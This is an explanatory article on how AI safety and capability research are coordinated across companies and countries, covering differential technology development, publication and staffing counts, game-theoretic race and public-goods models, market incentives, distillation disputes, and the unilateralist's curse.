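# Coordinating AI safety and capability research across independent groups and countries

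## What the two kinds of research are and who does them

Coordinating AI safety and capability research means getting artificial intelligence (AI) research groups to agree, at least partly, on what they work on and in what order. These groups include companies, universities, government bodies and charities in many countries, and nobody directs all of them. Most of their work is capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful. A much smaller part is safety research, which is meant to keep those systems from causing harm. Many researchers and some governments want safety research to make up a larger share of the total, while others doubt that anyone can or should steer the balance.

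Safety-focused research mainly aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, or to detect and limit that harm. One example is testing whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. Another is developing safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and building filters for those it fails to refuse.

Capability-focused research aims mainly to make AI systems do more, or do the same things at lower cost. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions a famous example, the deep residual networks that a team under Kaiming He introduced in 2015 at Microsoft's research laboratory in China. Each block of layers in such a network adds a correction to its input instead of computing a fresh output, which lets engineers train much deeper networks than before.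 Other research reduces cost. "Mixture-of-experts" models, for example, cost less to use than other models of the same size because they run only part of the network for each piece of text. Researchers disagree about where safety research ends and capability research begins, partly because, as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) points out, a more intelligent model may also avoid failures more easily.

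Bucknall and colleagues, who focus on the risk of working with a rival, distinguish three terms that are often confused. Coordination means parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, but pursue them separately. Collaboration means they do the work jointly, and cooperation covers both. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union coordinated when they signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which they affirmed shared intentions for AI but set up no joint effort. The American and British AI safety institutes (government bodies that test AI models and study their risks) collaborated when they ran a joint testing exercise. Other scholars define the terms differently, but the distinction matters in practice because two governments can coordinate without their researchers sharing any work.

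### Differential technological development

The idea behind changing the balance is older than today's AI systems. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that a technology with large commercial potential would probably get built despite attempts to ban it, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for self-replicating nanobots, where a single breach could wipe out humanity. People can still influence how fast each technology develops, and so perhaps the order in which technologies arrive.

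Bostrom proposed holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. In biotechnology, it meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He counted a development as neutral if it helped attack and defence equally, unless it came from a country one considers responsible.

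Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the idea for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development*. They distinguish protective technologies by how they act, and Anders Sandberg, one of the group, illustrates the distinctions in his own chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology modifies a dangerous technology, as permissive action links do by blocking unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. A defensive technology leaves the dangerous technology basically unchanged and reduces the damage; Sandberg's example is the seat belt. A substitute does the same job at lower risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. Most safety-focused AI research aims at safety technology, since it changes the AI system itself.

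Sandbrink and colleagues made their proposal more modest as they revised it. The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) offered a "principle" of responsible innovation. By the end of 2023 they described it as one lens to use alongside broader governance, and the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped Bostrom's term. Every version requires people to be able to anticipate what a technology will do and to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find both "sometimes viable", which is a fairly weak claim.

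Slowing a dangerous technology, unlike speeding a protective one, works only while nearly everyone who could build it holds back. Sandberg finds that past bans tend to work where the necessary infrastructure is large and visible, where few people want the technology, or where a single authority decides. They tend to fail where people can develop the technology cheaply and in secret and have strong reasons to do so. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy, whereas the bans on human reproductive cloning held mainly because very few people wanted it. AI fits neither pattern neatly. Training the most capable models takes large, visible data centres, but a great many people want the results, and anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it.

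Speeding up a protective technology requires much less agreement than slowing a dangerous one. One willing funder is enough, even if all the others think the project is worthless. Sandberg notes that new money for a field also meets less resistance than a cut. For AI, he considers it more plausible to develop ways of making systems safe than to give up something so desirable. Slowing can still be useful. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of imperfect bans, since people are right to fit locks even though a lock won't stop a determined burglar.

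There is also an argument that slowing down makes things worse. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) sets out a small model in which large organisations provide the defence and small ones, among them the attackers, have access only to older technology. Let technology grow at rate g per year and let the small organisations lag by T years. Write s and o for the fractions of technology that serve safety and offence. The ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is then

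(s / o) × (1 + g)^T

and it rises with g, because a lag of T years is worth more when science moves quickly. With a lag of 20 years, growth of 2% a year multiplies the ratio by about 1.5, and growth of 4% by about 2.2. The model then lets AI hand small organisations a fraction x of the technology they would otherwise have had to wait for. The ratio becomes

s / (o × [x + (1 − x) / (1 + g)^T])

which still rises with g as long as x is below 1, but by less. If x is one half, the multipliers of 1.5 and 2.2 shrink to about 1.2 and 1.4. The case for speed therefore weakens as AI gives small groups more of what large ones have. It also depends on where the danger comes from. If a large organisation loses control of its own most advanced system, the backwardness of small organisations protects nobody.

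The main objection to differential technological development is that nobody can foresee which technologies will be protective. The objection stems from a dilemma named after the British historian of science David Collingridge. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes it as a tension between knowledge and control. While a technology is young enough to redirect, people know too little about its effects, and by the time they know enough, it is hard to change. People have misjudged technologies before. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military use for it, and American engineers drew on it for the stealth bomber.

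Nielsen adds cases that well-informed people still argue about. A missile shield can protect a country but may also make it feel freer to strike first. His most telling case for AI is Bostrom's own 2002 paper, which listed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies to speed up because it could help against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would classify it that way now.

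Sandberg replies that foresight often fails but can work under some conditions. It works when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell from the energy that nuclear reactions release that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one. Foresight also works when a technology improves in small steps along a steady trend, or spreads slowly enough for people to watch what happens, as with car safety. His clearest current example is encryption that can withstand quantum computers, because everybody can see the threat coming and the remedy acts on it directly.

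He concedes that general-purpose technologies are much harder to judge, and AI is among the most general, so the reply applies only partly to AI. The reply seems more convincing for a filter that blocks requests about nerve agents than for a new training method whose later uses nobody knows. Nielsen's own remedy is to have independent people regularly re-examine whether a line of work is still protective.

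Choosing correctly may not be enough either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence, because defence would have to succeed in every relevant domain and some future weapons may be far easier to build than to stop. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that as AI systems take over more of the research, safety work may speed up less than capability work, because progress in safety is harder to measure.

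### Who does the research and who decides

A handful of companies build the most powerful systems, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. These frontier developers include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Their managers decide how to divide staff and compute (the computing power used to train, test or run models) between projects, under pressure from investors and competitors. Governments sometimes step in. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, and officials were to approve access customer by customer, according to press reports that Hashim (2026) discusses in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Such an order affects what a company may sell and when, but not its research agenda.

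Open-weight developers publish the trained parameters of their models so anyone can download and run the models. The Chinese company Alibaba has released many models this way. The developer chooses what to train, but after release it cannot control what other people do with the model, including whether they remove its safeguards.

University researchers mostly choose their own topics, within the limits of their grants. Sandberg says academic research follows funding "perhaps too readily", so ministries, research councils and foundations decide a good part of what gets studied. Universities also lose people to AI companies. Hashim reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in economics, philosophy or political science, and that access to unreleased systems may attract academics even more than the pay.

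Government institutes get their mandates from the governments that fund them, so a new government can change them. Non-profits range from technical laboratories to policy groups. Many depend on a few large donors, whose priorities shape what gets studied.

### How much of the research concerns safety

The most systematic public counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, and that output grew by 312% over the period. AI research as a whole also grew, so safety still made up only about 2% of it.

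ETO defines safety research very broadly. It trained a machine-learning classifier to pick out articles on safety, security and related concerns, and warns that the classifier makes some mistakes. Prominent topics in the previous edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, included data poisoning, explainable models, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. A reader who cares mainly about catastrophic accidents would count far fewer articles. But ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese and all research kept private, including companies' unpublished safety work. The 2% could therefore be too high or too low.

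ETO has since published a table by country for 2019 to 2024. In it, the United States has 11,829 articles, or 21% of the world total, and its output grew by 66% over the period. China has 6,772 articles, or 12%, and its output grew by 365%. Germany, the United Kingdom and India follow with 4% to 5% each. In the comparison of successive editions below, the last total is calculated from the country shares, and "most cited" means roughly the top tenth of articles by citations.

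| Period | Safety articles | US share | China share | US share of most cited | China share of most cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

Part of the fall in the American share probably comes from a change in the data, whether in the set of articles, the classifier or the information about authors, rather than from a retreat. Faster growth elsewhere explains some of the fall in share, but it can't explain why the number of American articles also fell. Thirty percent of 45,000 is about 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023, and the next edition has only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. Moving the window forward by a year replaces an early year with a later one, which should raise the count in a growing field.

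Missing data on authors' countries could well explain some of the drop in the American share. ETO cautions that some articles lack this information, and each one lowers every country's share. The ten largest countries together account for only about 57% in the newest table, and China's share of the most-cited articles has also fallen, although its output more than quadrupled. The table supports the claim that Chinese safety research is growing faster than American, but it is poor evidence for how far the American share has really dropped.

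China's 12% is small compared with its share of AI research overall. In *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, Hung (2025) reports that China produced nearly 36% of all AI publications in 2025, while the United States and the European Union together produced less than 25%. Hung uses a different database and splits the credit for joint papers, so the 12% and 36% figures are not directly comparable. But ETO's own data also show that Chinese authors are less prevalent in safety research than in AI research overall.

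Publication databases also capture less and less of the companies' research, since researchers who move there publish less of their work in places that such databases cover. A rough estimate of safety staff dates from March 2026. The columnist Parmy Olson asked the main developers how many people they had working on safety, and when they declined to answer, she turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Her Mint column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai counted generously, including fellows on temporary contracts, but a search of public profiles will miss people. All the companies except xAI, which did not respond, called the estimate too low, and none gave a better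 one. Anthropic objected that safety is part of the work of all its key teams and that the figure of 119 for its own staff was a material understatement.

A wider count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, also covers non-profits and universities. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, it found about 1,100 full-time equivalents at 119 organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Its author guessed what fraction of the policy groups' staff worked on AI safety, so the total is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

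Compute may be a better measure than headcount because experiments on large models need a lot of it and companies can meter it. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate covers one week at one company, and Anthropic decided which work to count as safety.

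## Why separate groups underinvest in safety research

Separate groups will probably underinvest in safety research because much of it is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. If a company works out how to test whether a model would help somebody make a nerve agent, and publishes the method, its competitors and governments can use it for free, and people who have never heard of the company become a little safer. The company bears the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit, so it will tend to stop before the point that would be best for everyone. This is a better reason to expect a shortfall than a small share of staff or compute, which doesn't prove that safety research gets too little, since nobody knows how much it needs.

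### Eight groups and a shared benefit

Suppose eight groups can each do one unit of safety work. Each unit costs the group that does it 1 and produces benefits worth 4, which all eight share equally, so each receives 0.5. If only one group pays, it receives 0.5 and so loses 0.5 overall. If all eight pay, each receives 8 × 0.5 = 4 and gains 3 after its cost. If only three pay, every group receives 1.5, so each of the three gains 0.5 after its cost, while each of the other five gains 1.5.

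The outsiders have no reason to join. A group that joined would contribute 1 to raise everyone's benefit by 0.5, so its own gain would fall from 1.5 to 1. The same holds when all eight contribute, since a group that quits raises its gain from 3 to 3.5. Whatever the others do, each group is 0.5 better off not contributing. Eight groups that decide separately and consider only their own gain will therefore do no safety work, and together they forgo a gain of 24.

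Whether a group gains by funding safety research alone depends on its share of the benefit. If one unit of spending produces 4 units of benefit, split equally among three groups, each group gets back 1.33 for every unit it spends and would pay even if the others did nothing. A government whose citizens receive 30% of the benefit would get back 1.2, which is one reason governments may fund work that companies leave undone.

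The example leaves out a developer's own customers, who may pay for part of the work. A bank wants a model that doesn't leak its clients' data, and if the bank's business brings the developer another 0.6 per unit, the developer gets back 1.1 for each 1 it spends and does the work even if no other group contributes. The example also leaves out that groups that deal with each other year after year can make their contributions depend on what the others did last time.

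The eight-group example leaves out other factors that make the problem worse. Many harms fall on people outside all eight groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of intimate images made with AI without the victim's consent. The victim suffers harm that the AI company doesn't, so the company may have too little incentive to prevent it. The eight-group example also counts only money as a cost, but a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

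### The race model

A group that invests in safety research may lose ground to a competitor, and its work may also benefit others who didn't contribute. These are different problems, although they often occur together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the pressure to race into discounting (caring less about the future), the danger that one firm imposes on the others, and the contest for the prize. Many models of the contest start from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

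Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill largely decides the race, so a team gains little by dropping precautions.

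Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing its own. The simplest case is one where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e / µ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster, but only if the team wins, which makes it ε/n on average. Gain and cost balance at

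s = µ / (e × n)

and if this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

With two teams, µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, the formula gives a safety level of s = 1 and no risk of disaster. With five teams it gives s = 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. Reducing safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are. But with more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose AI causes the disaster, so the added danger matters less in its decision.

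What teams know also changes their choices. The table shows the probability of disaster at µ = 2 for the numbers of teams and levels of enmity that Armstrong and colleagues plotted, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
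| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is. With two teams and an enmity of 1, it sets its safety level at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25. When every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second-best team divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 1 ahead takes every precaution, but one that is only 0.25 ahead accepts a 75% chance of disaster to stay in front.

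There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, public knowledge of each team's capability can be safer than private knowledge. More teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

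These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and do not estimate the actual chance of an AI disaster. The teams choose only once, so they cannot respond when a rival speeds up or slows down. The team with the highest score always wins, luck plays no part, and safety always slows a team down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster would harm every firm equally.

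The most disputed assumption is that there is a single prize. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, object that competition in AI has no finish line. They argue that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer advances, and that AI products show few of the network effects that would keep the first company dominant. If they are right, coming second is worth quite a lot. In the model, this means lower enmity, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

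*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result about the number of competitors with a newer, different model. In it, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, more of that total goes to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each firm expects AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

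Their model also suggests caution about limiting computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few competitors, firms may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the risk.

### Luck, hostility and the chance to respond

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change the result about knowledge by letting luck play a part. Two states compete, and a state whose score is d ahead wins with probability

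1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 99% when m is 50. Armstrong and colleagues in effect made m infinite.

When luck matters, cutting precautions does little to help a state win, so states take fewer risks, especially in a close race. Public knowledge of capabilities then also lets a state that is far behind see that it is and stop taking risks. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Their model keeps the older result that the race is never more dangerous when states don't know even their own capability.

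The missile race of the 1950s supports the idea that a false belief about a rival can drive a race. Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The episode is weaker evidence about safety, because the missile counts don't show which precautions each side skipped.

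Emery-Xu and colleagues also include the public-good problem in their model of the race by letting the loser's carelessness add to the danger, as it would if both states ran hazardous tests during the race. Each state's precautions then partly protect its rival, so each takes fewer. If enmity is at its maximum, neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, and the winner's and loser's precautions count equally toward safety, the safety level can fall to half of what it would be if only the winner's counted.

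Whether a close race is the most dangerous kind depends on hostility as well as luck. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time and decide when to use it. The state that is behind waits until it catches up if the two are only moderately hostile or if it isn't very capable. A capable state that trails a bitter rival will instead use the technology early despite the risk, and the danger falls if it catches up.

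Making a technology safer can also raise the total risk. Stafford and colleagues show that states that have held back their most powerful version because it was too dangerous may start to use it once somebody makes it slightly safer. In that case, the unit of safety work in the eight-group example would yield less than 4 and might even do harm. The effect is strongest for small improvements. Once states would use the technology at full power anyway, further safety work reduces the risk.

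The competitors described so far either choose once or decide when to use a technology. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that watch each other and can change their research speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

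Suppose that two firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and that safety research advances half as fast as the firms could. If both slow down to match safety research, their profits grow by 5% a year and they run no risk. Both therefore do better by slowing down once racing carries a steady risk of more than about 5% a year, but they may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low, may either race or hold back when it is intermediate, and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. Holding back becomes harder if firms can hide their progress, because one can then build up a lead before its rival reacts. Knowing more about rivals usually hurts in the original race model, but it helps here because firms can respond to what they learn.

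The calculation includes only the firms' own losses, so a 4% yearly risk of a disaster that also killed or ruined other people would not stop them. Theorists also disagree about whether a large enough danger would restrain anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the prospect of coming second removes the value of waiting.

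Some executives suggest that they would hold back if their rivals did too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes this as a sign that firms would slow down if they were sure of each other. That problem is easier to solve than the one in the eight-group example, where a group does better by quitting even when everyone else contributes. But in the paper's model, if firms strongly suspect that a rival would never stop, they all race until disaster comes.

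### Crowding into well-rewarded research

Competition affects which problems researchers choose as well as how carefully they work. Suppose two teams can each solve one of two problems, and the first team to solve a problem earns its value, which is 10 for one problem and 4 for the other. If both teams work on the problem worth 10, each has an even chance of solving it first and expects to earn 5, which is more than the 4 it would certainly earn by switching. Both teams therefore stay, and the world gets one solution worth 10 instead of two worth a total of 14.

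Suppose the neglected problem is a safety problem worth 12 to the world, but the team that solves it still earns only 4. The teams behave as before, so the loss grows from 4 to 12.

Economists find both effects in much more general models. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows that competing firms put too many resources into the research areas with the highest returns, because each firm considers its own chance of success and ignores how much its entry reduces everyone else's. *The Direction of Innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) adds that firms race towards easy projects and neglect work whose value goes mostly to others. It also finds that common remedies such as patents and prizes can still leave firms working on the wrong projects, because a good policy would have to take account of inventions that nobody ends up making.

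The reasoning in both works fits safety research fairly well, though neither is about AI. A faster or cheaper model brings in revenue within months, while a better test for dangerous behaviour mostly benefits people who never pay for it. The same crowding could occur within safety research if many groups work on the topic that funders and journals currently favour and neglect duller ones.

### How competition can reward safety

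A company that sells an unreliable product loses customers, damages its reputation and may have to compensate people for harm. An accident costs it more when its customers can easily switch to a competitor. On this view, competition gives companies a reason to invest in safety, and a monopolist would be more likely to neglect it.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes safety investment in a market where one company provides a language model and several competing firms build services on it. His example is travel agencies with AI chatbots. A chatbot that gives customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking loses its agency money and damages its reputation, so each agency will either train the model further on its own data or pay the provider for a safer one.

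Tsoy's profit formula shows why competition strengthens the incentive to make products safer. Suppose two firms each have costs of 0.5 per unit, including the cost of accidents, and the keenest customer would pay 1. One firm then makes its chatbot safer, which cuts its costs to 0.4. If the two firms sell unrelated products, its profit before paying for the safety work rises by 44%. If their products are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), that profit rises by 78% and its rival's falls by 25%.

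Part of what a firm gains from spending on safety comes at its rivals' expense, so competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. This effect works in the opposite direction to the one in the race models. It doesn't show that firms spend enough for society, because industry profit leaves out harm to people outside the industry.

Competition can lead firms to release AI products too late or too early. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a firm may delay its release to learn from what happens to a rival's product. They also find that firms can release too early when being first brings a large advantage, and that this becomes more likely as their technologies grow more alike.

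The argument from competition is stronger for firms that use models than for the companies that train them. In Tsoy's analysis, the provider's safety work benefits every firm that builds on its model, but the provider recovers only part of that value through the fees it negotiates. It may therefore invest too little, much like a paying group in the eight-group example. In the same analysis, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, but a strict minimum can cut profits so far that the provider leaves the market.

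Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful, and his analysis covers errors such as offensive language or bad advice but not catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gets the cancellation terms right, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. Liability could make the developer count that harm too, but only up to what the company owns, because a court can't collect more than that.

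## Why one group's restraint changes little

Suppose a developer decides that a new training method would make models too good at breaking into computer networks, and drops the work. Other groups can still pursue the method, so how much safer the world becomes depends on how soon one of them gets the same result.

### How others get there

Other groups may work out for themselves what one group withholds. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. Google DeepMind released little information about AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, yet a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), several companies built their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

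In such cases, rivals also learn that something can be done at all, which makes it worth trying. Both examples are therefore better evidence about a company that releases a product and keeps the method secret than about one that stops before doing the work and so gives its rivals no proof that the method succeeds.

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, and others have moved the other way. A company that abandons a line of research may well lose the people who most wanted to pursue it. Published methods spread even when nobody changes jobs, and the largest companies still follow the academic literature. Releasing a model's weights spreads the most knowledge, since other groups get a finished model to study and train further.

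### Distillation

A group can learn from a rival's model without seeing its training method or weights. In distillation, the group sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller ones that cost less to run.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a company needs several-fold, but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. The evidence is patchy. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 62% and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 34%. Distillation also probably can't replace the large-scale trial and error that teaches models to reason in many settings.

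The practice has become a dispute between governments. Lawfare reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said Chinese companies had collected 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which the White House made a similar accusation. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies by name: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

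American officials said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*). Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that China's progress came from its own scientific work. She asked the United States to stop making false accusations and said the two countries should cooperate more on AI.

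Even if distillation took place, how much it helped is disputed. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Some American researchers, including OpenAI executive Dean Ball, think it may have helped Chinese companies earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent advances, Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* reports. Ball's view carries some extra weight because OpenAI is one of the companies whose models the Chinese firms are said to have copied. The newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation explains at most a small part of Moonshot's Kimi K3, but The Decoder sees K3's weaker results on cyber tasks as support for the accusation.

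If Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation, an American developer that stopped building stronger models, or kept its best one off the market, would slow them down too. If they depend on it only a little, they would reach the same capabilities almost as soon anyway. American restraint would therefore achieve more if the agencies are right than if the sceptics are.

### How much delay restraint buys

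Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do). It counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model's lead is no longer statistically significant. The lag is six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score.

Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and companies don't always release their best closed models. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on the center's own set, which included unpublished tests.

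In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it did about as well as a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can use similar capabilities without safeguards.

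These lags measure how long followers take to match a leader that goes ahead. They don't measure how much one group delays a capability by stopping, which is the difference between when the capability would appear with the group's work and when it would appear without it.

Suppose company A would release a new capability in January, company B would release the same capability in March, and an open-weight developer needs four months to copy whichever release comes first. If A holds back, the capability arrives in March instead of January, and the open-weight version in July instead of May. A's restraint delays both by two months, and the open-weight version still arrives four months after the first release. If B had been ahead of A all along, A's restraint would have caused no delay. But if B was relying on A's example and would have needed until October without it, the delay would be nine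 months.

The leading closed developers are often very close in capability. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and Google followed two weeks later with Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. If any one of the companies had held its model back that month, the general level of publicly available AI would hardly have changed. But a company can have a large lead in one capability that an overall index doesn't show, and it can then cause a longer delay by holding its model back.

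The delay could also exceed the measured lag if all the leading developers stopped together. The followers would then have no newer model to distil and no fresh proof of what is possible. The lags were all measured while the leaders kept going, so they are a poor guide to that case.

### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can fail even when nobody is chasing profit. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups that all care only about the common good but judge a project separately. If any one of them can carry it out alone, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but Austin thought the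 rabbits could do little harm.

Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each of n groups has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial and going ahead. Each group then holds back with probability 1 − p. If they judge independently, the probability that all of them hold back is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one goes ahead is what remains:

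1 − (1 − p)^n

If each group independently has a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 23% with five groups and about 64% with twenty. If one group promises never to go ahead and keeps its promise, the risk falls from 23% to 19% with five groups, but only from 64% to 62% with twenty.

The chance p that a single group wrongly goes ahead depends on how harmful the project is. Bostrom and colleagues model each group's estimate of the project's value as the true value plus a random error. If the harm equals one standard deviation of that error, p is about 16%, and the chance that at least one of four groups goes ahead is about 50%. If the harm is twice as large, p falls to about 2% and the chance with four groups falls to about 9%. The unilateralist's curse is therefore worst for moderately harmful projects, which are easier to mistake for beneficial ones.

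Real groups don't judge independently, because AI researchers read the same papers, use the same tests and move between the same companies. If all the groups always reached the same verdict, the risk would stay at 5% however many groups there were. The table also includes a simple case in between, in which the groups share one verdict half the time and judge independently the other half.

| Groups | Independent judgement | Shared half the time | Always shared |
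|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 35% | 5% |

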